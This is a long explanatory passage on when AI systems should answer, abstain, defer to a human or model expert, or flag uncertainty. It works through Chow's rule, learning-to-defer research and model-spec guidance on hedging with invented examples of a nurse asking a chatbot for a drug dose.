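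With a penalty of 4, the system following Chow's rule gives only the five answers with confidence above 80%. They score a total of 0 because the one mistake cancels the four correct answers. The system would have scored higher if it had stopped after three, but it had no way of knowing that. If its confidence is accurate, five answers like these score a total of 2.8 on average. The rule gives the best result over many questions, but another cutoff can score higher on a particular set of ten.

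Real systems can avoid many errors by leaving a small share of questions unanswered. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The classifier was 93.5% accurate when it had to label every image. The paper then set a limit on the error rate and chose a threshold for answering, designed to keep errors within that limit with high probability. With a limit of 1%, the classifier labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it labelled 96.0% of the images.

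Requiring a system to make no errors can force it to reject far more inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied an idealised case in which the training labels contain no mistakes and the true rule is among those the system considers. The system can then guarantee zero errors by answering only when all the rules that fit its training examples agree. If it considers only finitely many rules, rejections become rare as examples accumulate. But even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, some patterns of data force the system to reject every input to guarantee zero errors.

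### Costs, a risk limit or a coverage target

Chow's rule requires known costs, which designers often cannot supply. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where it is hard to put a number on the cost of doing so. Franc and colleagues add that the cost of an error and the cost of declining to answer may be measured in different physical units. They compare three ways to define the best selective classifier.

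Under *fixed penalties*, the designer sets a penalty for errors and another for abstentions, and the system minimises the average penalty. Under *capped risk*, the designer sets the highest acceptable selective risk, and the system answers as many questions as it can within that limit. Under *required coverage*, the designer sets the smallest share of questions the system must answer, and the system keeps selective risk as low as possible.

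The system gives five of the ten invented answers when the penalty is 4. It gives seven, one of them wrong, when risk is capped at 15%, and nine, two of them wrong, when it must answer at least nine questions out of ten.

Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations have an optimal solution of the same form. The system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss is above a threshold. Only the threshold depends on the formulation. If many answers have an expected loss exactly at the threshold, the system may have to release some of them at random.

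Under the 15% cap, the system gives the seventh answer despite having only 65% confidence in it, because the safer answers lower the average error rate. On its own, at a penalty of 4, that answer has an expected score of −0.75, so a system following Chow's rule would withhold it. A hospital that adopts a 15% cap could therefore show the nurse a dose with a 35% chance of being wrong while staying within its limit.

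The formulations also differ in what they require of the confidence score. With fixed costs, the system compares its confidence with λ/(1 + λ), so the score has to be calibrated. With a risk cap or a coverage target, the score only has to rank answers correctly, because the designer can tune the threshold on questions with known answers. For example, the model described earlier gives 99% confidence to every right answer and 90% to every wrong one. A threshold of 80% would let all its errors through, but tuning the threshold to 95% would stop them all.

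### The nurse's question worked through

Staying silent is only one alternative to a plain answer. The following example uses invented numbers to compare all four responses to the nurse's question about a dose. The chatbot's dose is right with probability 0.7, and a wrong dose has a penalty of 4.

*Answering plainly* scores 0.7 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.5. *Abstaining* scores 0, so silence is better, as the 80% threshold implies.

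*Flagging* depends on what users do with the warning. Suppose a share c of them check the dose, a check costs 0.1 in time and effort, and it catches 90% of errors. A caught error scores 0, since the user is left without an answer. For a user who checks, the average score is

0.7 − 4 × 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.48

A user who ignores the warning gets −0.5, the same as with a plain answer. Across all users, the flagged answer therefore scores

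−0.5 × (1 − c) + 0.48 × c = −0.5 + 0.98c

This is above 0 only if c is more than about 0.51, so flagging beats silence only if at least 51% of users check.

*Deferring* sends the question to a pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, with a penalty of 0.3 for the delay and the pharmacist's attention. It scores 0.95 − 4 × 0.05 − 0.3 = 0.45. Flagging would score higher only if about 97% of users checked.

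The order of the options changes with the penalty:

| Response | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 0.40 | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| Flag, and half of users check | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.84 |
| Flag, and all users check | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Defer to the pharmacist | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty is 1, every other response is better than silence. When the penalty is 9, a plain answer is very bad. Flagging is then the best choice if everyone checks, but it is worse than silence if only half do.

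These results depend on the assumptions that a check never leads a user to throw out a correct dose and that users are as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one. The pharmacist is also assumed to be available and to work independently of the chatbot's figure. Every wrong dose is treated as equally harmful, although a tenfold error is worse than a slight one. The last assumption is that a nurse who gets no answer waits or looks elsewhere instead of guessing, and that the delay does no harm.

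This result depends heavily on the assumptions about checking. If a check also supplies the correct dose whenever it catches an error, flagging beats silence once 40% of users check. If it catches only half of the errors, flagging can't beat silence even when everyone checks. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting where checks may well be this weak. The AI agents in the paper answer clinical questions by writing database queries, which clinicians can rarely audit.

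A good alternative also raises the confidence needed for a plain answer. With a penalty of 4, a plain answer is better than silence when confidence is above 80%. It is better than referring the user to the pharmacist, which scores 0.45, only when confidence is above 89%. A chatbot with a pharmacist on call should therefore withhold some doses that it should state if its only other option were silence.

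### When a plain answer is best

When an error would do little harm, answering can be worthwhile even at low confidence. If an error is only a quarter as bad as a correct answer is good, answering is better than staying silent above 20% confidence. The harm depends on the question, and Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. Someone trying to remember a film title loses almost nothing by hearing a wrong one, so a chatbot that abstains or surrounds the title with warnings is less useful and protects nobody.

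Quick, reliable checking has a similar effect, even when an unnoticed error would be serious. Suppose a programmer runs every suggested fix through a test suite that takes seconds and catches 99% of faulty fixes. If running the tests subtracts 0.05 from the score and an undetected fault subtracts 4, a fix with only a 30% chance of working scores about +0.22. Without the tests it would score −2.5. For the same reason, it made sense for ChatGPT to attempt 87 open mathematics problems, of which it solved nine. The Lean kernel could reject a false proof, so a failed attempt mainly wasted computing time. This reasoning holds only if someone actually runs the check, and a programmer may skip a test suite that takes nine hours.

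Answering can be better than staying silent when someone has asked for a guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest the instruction "Make your best guess even if you are unsure" for questions with no penalty, where the confidence threshold for answering is 0% and abstaining can never score higher than answering. A scientist who asks for ten possible explanations for an odd result doesn't expect most of them to be right. A good conjecture can be useful because it suggests an experiment, even if the experiment refutes it. Readers who see the request will know that the answer is a guess, but that context is lost if someone later copies the answer into a report as a finding.

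In an emergency, silence does harm of its own. If abstaining scores −s instead of 0, the general formula gives a threshold of

(λ − s)/(1 + λ)

Suppose the nurse's patient is deteriorating, nobody else can be reached, and going without a dose scores −1. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, the threshold for answering falls from 80% to 60%. The chatbot's answer, which is 70% likely to be right, has an expected score of −0.5, which is better than the −1 for silence. If silence also scored −4, any answer with some chance of being right would be worth giving.

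Emergencies can also make errors more harmful. If this patient's condition makes a wrong dose more dangerous and the penalty is 9, the threshold returns to 80% and the chatbot should not give a dose, though it can still say whom to call. The case for a plain answer is strongest when delay is clearly worse than a mistake and nobody better informed can be reached.

### Unknown costs and different users

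One objection is that the system rarely knows how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues concede that a penalty would ideally reflect real-world harm, but they call this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions instead, even a somewhat arbitrary one. This works well for a test, where everyone can see the scoring, but a hospital would still have to decide which threshold to use.

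Deciding whether to answer seldom requires an exact penalty for being wrong. An answer with probability p of being correct is worth giving as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than p/(1 − p) times the benefit of a right one. For the 70% dose, that limit is about 2.3, so a plain answer is ruled out whether a wrong dose is 4 or 40 times as bad as a right one is good. Charoenphakdee and colleagues similarly note that if the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Precision matters only near the borderline, where a mistaken choice also does the least harm.

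Differences between users are harder to deal with. A pharmacology student revising for an exam might type the same question as the nurse, but the penalty for an error might be only 0.5 for the student. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores an average of 0.55 for the student and −0.5 for the nurse. If half the people asking are students and half are nurses, answering everyone scores 0.025 on average, while answering only the students scores 0.275. The chatbot may be able to tell from the conversation which kind of user it has, or it can ask.

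An AI system could also report the probability and let each person apply their own threshold. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) shows why this can be more useful than giving the likelier answer. If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, the prediction "no cancer" will probably turn out right, but a doctor who knew about the 30% might plan very different care. The number helps only if it is accurate and the user understands it, which is hard to assume when a chatbot's user is a stranger.

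### When the confidence is wrong

The most serious objection is that p may be wrong. If the chatbot is 85% confident in a dose that has only a 70% chance of being right, its confidence clears the 80% threshold and its expected score is calculated as 0.25, but it actually scores −0.5 on average. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images that combine data from several sensors, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. A hospital could similarly set a higher threshold for types of drug on which its chatbot has been overconfident.

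Fisch and colleagues train a second network to recognise inputs on which the first network's confidence is unreliable, so that the system can withhold the confidence score or warn about it. This reduced calibration error on several image tasks and on lung-cancer risk prediction, though the researchers caution that the method isn't guaranteed to work on new kinds of data.

Song and colleagues show how much a corrected probability can help. They tested GPT-4o as an agent answering questions about an intensive-care database. About 3% of the questions had no answer in the data, and refusing one of these earned a point, so a system that refused everything scored 0.03 per question. On its own, the agent answered 84% of the questions, and 54% of those answers were right. It scored 0.08 per question when each wrong answer lost 1 point, and −3.02 when each lost 9.

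The researchers then trained small classifiers to estimate from the agent's reasoning, queries and results whether its answer was right. They recalibrated the estimates on separate questions and applied Chow's rule. At a penalty of 1, coverage fell to 55%, accuracy on the delivered answers rose to 69%, and the score rose to 0.24. At penalties of 4 and 9, the system delivered few or no answers and scored about the same as if it had refused every question, so the rule prevented large losses but didn't make the unreliable agent useful.

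Telling a model the confidence threshold for answering does not reliably make it abstain when it should. Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 factual questions and told them how answers would be scored. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by abstaining every time. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) suggests that the problem is partly how models use their confidence. As the penalties for wrong answers rose, the models' stated confidence stayed stable and remained useful for ranking answers, but the models did not abstain as often as the penalties warranted.

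Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found an even weaker response to the threshold in 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point.

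Moon also had ordinary code, rather than the models, decide when to abstain. He recalibrated the models' P(True) scores, the probabilities they gave to their own answers being correct, and had the code apply the threshold. On questions from the collection used for recalibration, this clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50%, though the advantage was uncertain at 75% and small at 90%. But when he recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, which ranged from famous subjects to obscure ones, the code did worse than the "I abstain" line at 75%. A hospital that tunes its threshold on common drugs therefore can't assume the threshold will work for the uncommon drug the nurse is asking about.

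## When should the question go to someone else?

A threshold on the chatbot's confidence doesn't account for who would answer instead. That doesn't matter if the chatbot simply declines to answer, but if it defers to a particular pharmacist or another system, the value of deferring depends on how often that expert is right about similar questions.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that checks for melanoma and can pass cases to a doctor. The model is often wrong about melanomas without pigment, so a confidence threshold would send all of those to the doctor. But if the doctor is wrong about them even more often, the model should diagnose them itself despite its low confidence. When the doctor knows an illness well, the model should pass on more cases than its confidence alone would suggest.

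### The rule for deferring

Let p be the probability that the system's best answer to a question is right, and q the probability that the expert's answer would be right. If consulting the expert takes no time or money and all errors are equally bad, the system should defer to the expert whenever q is at least as large as p. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that this rule gives the lowest possible error rate for the system and the expert together.

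A consultation usually costs something. In the scoring used earlier, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses λ. If a consultation costs k, the system's own answer scores p − λ(1 − p) on average and the expert's scores q − λ(1 − q) − k. Deferring is better when

q − p > k/(1 + λ)

With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer and 0.3 for referring the question, a referral is worthwhile only if the expert's chance of being right exceeds the system's by more than 6 percentage points. That is why a chatbot with a 95%-accurate pharmacist on call needed 89% confidence to give a plain answer.

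The three cases below are invented:

| Question about a dose | Chatbot is right (p) | Pharmacist is right (q) | If consulting is free | If consulting costs 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common painkiller | 97% | 98% | Defer | Keep |
| The nurse's uncommon drug | 70% | 95% | Defer | Defer |
| A rare-disease drug that this pharmacist has never dispensed | 60% | 45% | Keep | Keep |

The pharmacist is slightly better on the painkiller question, but not by enough to justify the call. After counting the call, the pharmacist scores 0.60 and the chatbot 0.85. A plain 80% threshold would send both the nurse's question and the one about the rare-disease drug to the pharmacist, who would score −2.05 on the rare-disease question, against −1 for the chatbot.

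Giving no answer would beat them both on that last question, because it scores 0. Research on deferral mostly leaves this option out because, as Madras and colleagues note, somebody often has to decide every case, as when a judge must grant or refuse bail. But the chatbot on the ward can withhold the dose, and here it should do that rather than call a pharmacist who is likely to be wrong.

An expert can be the better choice even if the system makes perfect use of its information, because the expert may have more. For example, a pharmacist can open a patient's record. A chatbot can't see the record, but it can learn from past cases how often the pharmacist answers such questions correctly.

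### Learning from the expert's record

In practice, p and q are unknown, so the system has to estimate them, or at least learn which is larger. *Learning to defer* does this with past cases that include the question, the correct answer and the expert's answer. Madras and colleagues train the system to minimise

total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × expert's loss]

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it keeps it. Training changes both the model's predictions and its choices of s, but it can't change the expert.

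If the expert's loss is the same in every case, this formula becomes the one for abstaining at a fixed penalty, so abstention is a special case of deferral. Real experts handle some cases better than others, and they can also be unfair. If a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased model should refer fewer of that group's cases to the doctor. Madras and colleagues tested their method with simulated decision-makers who were highly accurate, strongly biased or inconsistent between groups, and found that it improved the accuracy or fairness of the whole system.

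Counting errors directly makes a poor training signal, because a small change in a model's weights usually changes no decision at all. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag found one for deferral by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total of 1 among the possible answers and "defer", and its loss on each case is

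−log(share of the correct answer) − e × log(share of "defer")

where e is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the second term vanishes and the model simply learns the correct answer. When the expert was right, a larger share for "defer" also lowers the loss.

This loss is smallest when each answer i, which has probability pᵢ of being correct, gets a share of pᵢ/(1 + q) and "defer" gets q/(1 + q). For the nurse's drug, the best dose gets 0.70/1.95, or 36%, and "defer" gets 0.95/1.95, or 49%, so the system defers. For the rare-disease drug, the best dose gets 41% and "defer" gets 31%, so the system answers the question itself. Dividing all the probabilities by 1 + q doesn't change their order, so the largest share always matches the optimal rule.

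A simpler approach is to train the model alone, estimate how often it and the expert are right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can go wrong when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, an expert is always right about the larger of two groups of cases, and the model can separate cases only with a straight line. If the model is trained alone, it draws a compromise line that is likely to suit neither group. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and use its line on the smaller group.

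Their proof of consistency, however, covers a model that could learn any function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) point to later work showing that, with a more limited model, minimising the 2020 loss might not find a perfect division of cases between model and expert even if one exists. They constructed losses that guarantee finding such a division, including for systems with several experts.

### Leaving the model as it is

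Most organisations that use a large language model can't retrain it every time their staff changes. The *two-stage* method avoids this. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), a doctoral thesis by Anqi Mao, describes a first stage that trains the predictor and a second that keeps it fixed and trains only the deferral function. Mao and colleagues treat the fixed predictor as one more expert on a list. Each expert j has a cost, such as

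cost of choosing j = 1 if j is wrong (0 if right) + cost of consulting j

and the system learns to choose the expert with the lowest expected cost for each question.

*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for keeping a large language model fixed and training only the deferral function. Strong models already exist, and retraining them alongside a deferral function can take too much computing power. Their developers may also have trained them on private data and released only the finished models. A fixed model, however, can't learn to specialise in the cases its expert gets wrong, as the straight-line model did. This probably matters less for a large general model, which doesn't have to give up one group of cases to learn another.

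### Deferral in medical screening

CoDoC, a system from Google Research and Google DeepMind, applies the two-stage idea to medical images. It learns when to rely on a diagnostic AI and when to rely on clinicians, without changing the AI. According to *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, CoDoC needs only the AI's predictions on images the AI was not trained on, the clinicians' diagnoses of the same images, and the true disease labels.

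The researchers compared CoDoC with British breast screening, in which two readers examine each mammogram and an arbitrator steps in if needed. CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers, and it would have cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% for three of five commercial AI systems, so the benefit depends on which AI the clinicians use. Google DeepMind (2023) describes these settings as hypothetical. The mammograms came from a stored, de-identified dataset, and no patient's care depended on the result.

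Passing some questions to a person helps because people and models have different strengths. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing the early stages. A system that chose between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 73.7 to 92.0%.

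Results from working clinics are more mixed. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports on a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms because the AI had classified the rest as low risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, but the share of women called back for more tests also rose by nearly 15%. About the same proportion of those called back had cancer as before, so false alarms must have risen too. The AI sorted mammograms by risk without estimating how well a radiologist would read each one, so the study is more a test of partial automation than of learning to defer.

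### Passing the question to a stronger model

The expert can also be another model. A *router* chooses a model based on the question, before any model has answered. A *cascade* runs a cheap model first and passes the question to a more expensive one if the first answer looks doubtful. The cascade can judge this using any of the confidence signals described earlier, or the cheap model can be trained to abstain.

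Suppose a small model costs 1 unit per question and a large one costs 10. A cascade that tries the small model first and sends 30% of the questions to the large one costs 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 units per question on average, less than half the price of always using the large model. If it sends more than 90%, it costs more than always using the large model.

Suppose also that the small model is right on 90% of the questions it keeps, and that the large model would be right on 95% of those but only 60% of the ones passed on. The cascade then gets 81% right, and the large model alone would get 84.5%. The rule for q should use the 60%, because the large model's overall accuracy of 84.5% greatly overstates its accuracy on the questions passed on. Models also share some of their mistakes, as Davidson and colleagues found with stock prices, so the larger one may fail on the same questions the smaller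 one passed on, and its answer is still unchecked.

Routers have a problem of their own when one model is best for most questions. They can learn to pick it every time, or to ignore it completely if it is expensive. Cortes and colleagues trained a small router on 4,000 questions to choose among Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The test used mathematics and history questions from MMLU. The table shows how often each method chose the largest model:

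| Setting | Best possible policy | Earlier two-stage method | New method (MILD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only errors count | 82.2% | 99.6% | 83.3% |
| Errors and running costs count | 31.2% | 0% | 17.9% |

MILD requires more confidence before it picks the dominant model, so less-used models are more likely to be chosen. This hardly helped when only errors counted. The error rate was 43.8% with the earlier method and 42.5% with MILD, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. When running costs counted as well, the earlier method sent every question to the smallest model, and MILD lowered the combined loss from 0.928 to 0.813. Always choosing the dominant model therefore does little harm as long as that model costs nothing extra to run.

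Imbalance could do more harm with human experts. If a kidney specialist is the best person for only a few questions a month, a router may get too few examples to learn to send them to her. The experiment didn't test this, because its experts were three sizes of the same model and the largest was usually the best.

### Experts who tire

So far q has depended only on the question, but people also get better and worse during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% by late morning.

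A change of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose the chatbot is 82% likely to be right about a dose, and a call to a pharmacist is justified if the pharmacist is at least 6 points more accurate. A rested pharmacist who is right 95% of the time is 13 points better, so the chatbot should call. If fatigue lowers the pharmacist's accuracy to 85%, the gap is only 3 points and the chatbot should answer the question itself.

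Mou and colleagues tested two ways to let the deferral decision vary with time. The first learns a separate deferral rule for each step of a work session. The second uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one case to the next and also receives the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy changed over the working week, the average AUROC for the system and radiologist together rose from 0.792 with ordinary learning to defer to 0.837 with separate rules and 0.836 with the recurrent network. For a simulated emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806.

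These gains are probably larger than a hospital would get. The pattern of fatigue came from a real study of radiology residents, but the researchers amplified it to make the methods easier to tell apart. In a separate test with images of everyday objects and animals, withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, so knowing the usual pattern of a shift was nearly enough. Recent answers became more useful when the expert departed from that pattern, for example in a temporary slump.

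The system can measure an expert's performance only on the cases it passes to them. If it stops deferring to a radiologist because it classifies her as too tired, it won't detect when she recovers after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. They also warn that an employer could use these performance records to monitor individual workers.

### Experts with a queue

A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time may have twelve questions waiting. Each new one delays those behind it, so the cost of a consultation grows with the backlog. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best policy for a language model that shares a limited queue with human experts. They assume the experts are always right, which makes q equal to 1. The system should defer when the model's chance of being right is below

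1 − (full cost of deferring)/(cost of an error)

where the full cost includes the expert's time and the expected delay to later questions.

On the ward's scale, a wrong answer scores 5 points less than a right one when the penalty is 4. If passing a question to the pharmacist loses 0.3 points when the queue is empty, the chatbot should pass on any answer whose chance of being right is below 1 − 0.3/5, or 94%. If a long queue raises the total loss to 2 points, the threshold drops to 60%, and the dose with a 70% chance of being right no longer goes to the pharmacist. That dose is as likely to be wrong as before, but passing it on now does more harm to the other patients.

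The system also has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. In this setting, it gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it, and only after the question has waited in the queue. A few lucky results could make its estimate too high, and it would then stop sending such answers for review, leaving the error uncorrected. Saketos and colleagues guard against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which rises as reviews come in, so the system defers more at first. In tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next one could arrive, but it was essential when they worked more slowly.

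Two of the assumptions are generous: that the designer knows how much harm each error and each delay does, and that the experts never make mistakes. A long queue increases the harm from delay, and it may well also make real experts hurry, which would lower q.

### Answers that need correcting

Deferring normally means using the expert's answer as it stands, which wastes useful information when the expert's errors are predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather model that tracks daily temperature changes well but always forecasts too high.

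Suppose a weather model's forecasts are 3 degrees too high on average, with a further random error of about 1 degree, so its average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10. The AI system's own forecast has an average squared error of 4, and consulting the weather model adds a penalty of 1. If the system uses the model's forecast unchanged, the total is 11, and the model isn't worth consulting. If the system first subtracts 3 degrees, the total falls to 2, and consulting the model is clearly better.

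The system has to learn the correction while it decides whether to request further answers. Early on, the correction is poor, so a useful expert can look useless, and a system that stops asking never learns to do better. Montreuil and colleagues allow for this by crediting experts with the improvement that a finished correction might bring. On four data series, their method had a lower total penalty than seven others that used experts' answers unchanged. For daily temperatures in Melbourne, with simulated sensors as the experts, the average penalty was 4.49, against 4.61 for the next best method. When they raised the penalty for consulting an expert in another weather series, the system went from asking an expert on 96% of forecasts to 0.1%.

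Subtracting a constant error works for numbers whose true values soon become known. A hospital rarely learns that quickly what the right dose was, and a written explanation has no constant error to subtract. Also, if a chatbot changed a pharmacist's dose without saying so, nobody would be clearly responsible for the figure.

### When no expert is available

In the last two studies, the system's own answer stands if no expert can take the question. Saketos and colleagues' system keeps a question when the queue is full, and Montreuil and colleagues' system uses its own forecast when every expert is absent. That is reasonable for a weather forecast, where some number has to go out. The nurse's chatbot can also flag its answer or stay silent, so when no pharmacist is available, it should use the scores worked out earlier to choose between those options and a plain answer.

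The chatbot often doesn't know whether anyone will answer the phone. Suppose the pharmacist answers with probability a, and the 0.3 for delay and effort is subtracted whether or not they answer. Deferring then scores 0.75a − 0.3, which is better than silence only if a is above 40%. If the pharmacist answers half the calls, deferring scores 0.075, well below the 0.48 for a flagged answer that the nurse is sure to check.

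Telling a user to "ask a doctor" defers the question only if the user can reach one. If the user has no doctor, or has an appointment three weeks away, it amounts to not answering. A general-purpose chatbot starts without values for q or a for the user, so it can't apply the rule properly until it asks whom the user can reach and how soon.

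## How should a model say that an answer is unchecked?

When there is no pharmacist to call, the nurse's chatbot may still help by giving the dose with a flag that it is unchecked. In the earlier example, where a wrong dose carried a penalty of 4, a flagged answer was better than no answer only if at least about half of users checked it. That example treated all flags alike, but a nurse learns much more from "I recalled this figure and have not looked it up" than from "I think".

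### What a flag can contain

A flag can give a *probability*, such as 70%, which a hospital can compare with a threshold. It can instead use a *phrase*, such as "probably", which is easier to read but vaguer. Some claims in a reply are usually more doubtful than others, so the system can also *mark the doubtful claim*. If a reply makes five independent claims and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%, and a nurse who saw only that figure wouldn't know which claim to check.

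A flag can also give the reason for doubt, what the system did and did not check, and how the user could check the answer. This information is separate from the probability that the answer is right. A chatbot may be 97% likely to be right about a common painkiller without looking it up, but still be unsure about a rare drug after finding that two references disagree.

Here are four versions of the answer to the nurse, with invented doses:

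| Version | Text on the nurse's screen |
|---|---|
| Plain | "Give 50 mg once a day." |
| Standing disclaimer | "Give 50 mg once a day. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." |
| Probability | "Give 50 mg once a day. I am about 70% confident in this dose." |
| Specific | "The usual adult dose is 100 mg once a day. For weak kidneys I recall 50 mg, but I have not checked that figure, because the drug reference is offline. The leaflet in the box should list the kidney dose." |

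The nurse can't tell from the plain version whether the chatbot recalled the dose or had just copied it from the hospital's reference. The disclaimer would appear under any dose, so it gives her no information about this one. She learns from the probability that about three in ten such answers are wrong, which is reason enough to check, but not whether the doubt concerns the drug, the kidneys or the timing. With the specific version, she has only one number to check and knows where to find it, but she doesn't know whether the chatbot's recollection is right 60% or 95% of the time. Adding the 70% would give her that information, but it would make the message even longer for someone in a hurry.

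The specific version also contains more statements that could be false. A model can make up "because the drug reference is offline" as easily as it can make up a dose. Ordinary software can fill in whether the system queried the reference, because that is recorded in a log. The model's reason for doubting its own recollection can't be filled in this way, so it deserves less trust than the list of checks.

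### Does a plain answer claim knowledge?

If 50 mg is the right dose, the plain version contains no false statement, but the nurse might still feel misled if she learned that the answer had a 30% chance of being wrong. Philosophers have long argued about when a speaker may properly assert something. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), defends the *knowledge norm*, under which one must assert something only if one knows it.

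One of his arguments uses a lottery. Someone holds one of a million tickets, and the draw has taken place, but nobody has announced the result. Although the ticket has almost certainly lost, a friend who flatly says "your ticket lost" seems to overstep, because she knows only the odds. The norm also explains why "How do you know?" is a fair reply to a plain statement, and why "it's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds wrong.

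Jennifer Lackey defends a weaker rule in "Norms of Assertion" (2007). What a speaker asserts must be reasonable for her to believe, but she needn't know or even believe it. Lackey imagines a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution because she recognises that the evidence supports it, and holds that this teacher asserts properly. The rule suits language models quite well, since a developer can apply it without first settling whether a model believes anything.

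Neither rule would let the chatbot plainly state a dose that is only 70% likely to be right, but the rules differ over answers with strong support. Suppose tests show that the chatbot gives the right dose for 97% of common painkillers. Lackey's rule would plausibly allow a plain answer, because that record is a good reason to believe the dose. For Williamson, a high probability alone is not enough, as the lottery example shows. The chatbot would have to know the dose, perhaps by having learned it from a reliable source, and it may be unable to tell whether it knows. Williamson accepts that people face the same difficulty, and he says that a speaker who reasonably but wrongly thinks she knows has an excuse.

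A system can comply with either rule by flagging that its answer is unchecked. "I recall 50 mg and have not checked it" is a claim about where the figure came from, and the system can have excellent grounds for it even when its grounds for the dose are poor. The rules cover only wording, so they don't settle whether the system should give the dose at all. A film title with a 30% chance of being right may be well worth offering, and both rules allow this as long as the system presents it as a guess. A strict reading of the knowledge norm would also require the system to hedge a great many answers that it gives from memory, which would make the hedges much less useful.

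### What the developers' rules require

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models to communicate uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior", and to do so more explicitly when they were less sure or an error could do more harm. They were to use ordinary language and avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. They were to say "I'm not sure" when they had no leading guess, and "I think" or "it might be" when they had a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. By default, the nurse would have got "I think it's 50 mg" rather than the version with a probability. The rule was a guideline, the lowest level of authority in the document, so a hospital's developer could have told the model to give the probability.

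OpenAI illustrated the rule with MD5 hashes, strings of 32 characters that a program computes from a piece of text. A model may give the hash of "hello" from memory because that hash appears all over the web. For the hash of "gremlin", it should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. Adding "I believe" doesn't excuse a guess that has almost no chance of being right, so a wrong hash still breaks the rule, though giving it without a hedge is worse. OpenAI also counts "it's hard to say" as a violation when a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should give the reported reasons and note that neither company has confirmed them.

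The 2025 text also ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer came first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking has no numbers attached, but the earlier dosing example can supply some. With a penalty of 4 and half of users checking, a flagged answer scores on average 0.95 if it is right and −2.25 if it is wrong. Flagging therefore beats silence when

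0.95p − 2.25(1 − p) > 0, or p > 70%

and a plain answer beats flagging when

p − 4(1 − p) > 0.95p − 2.25(1 − p), or p > 97%

With these numbers, the chatbot should stay silent below 70%, flag between 70% and 97%, and answer plainly above that. If all users checked, flagging would be worthwhile from about 36%, and the upper limit would stay at 97%.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revised version of the document, dated October 29, 2026 and organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. What the model "does" includes whether it looked anything up. The revision also removed most of the detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences, as KIberblick's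 *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports.

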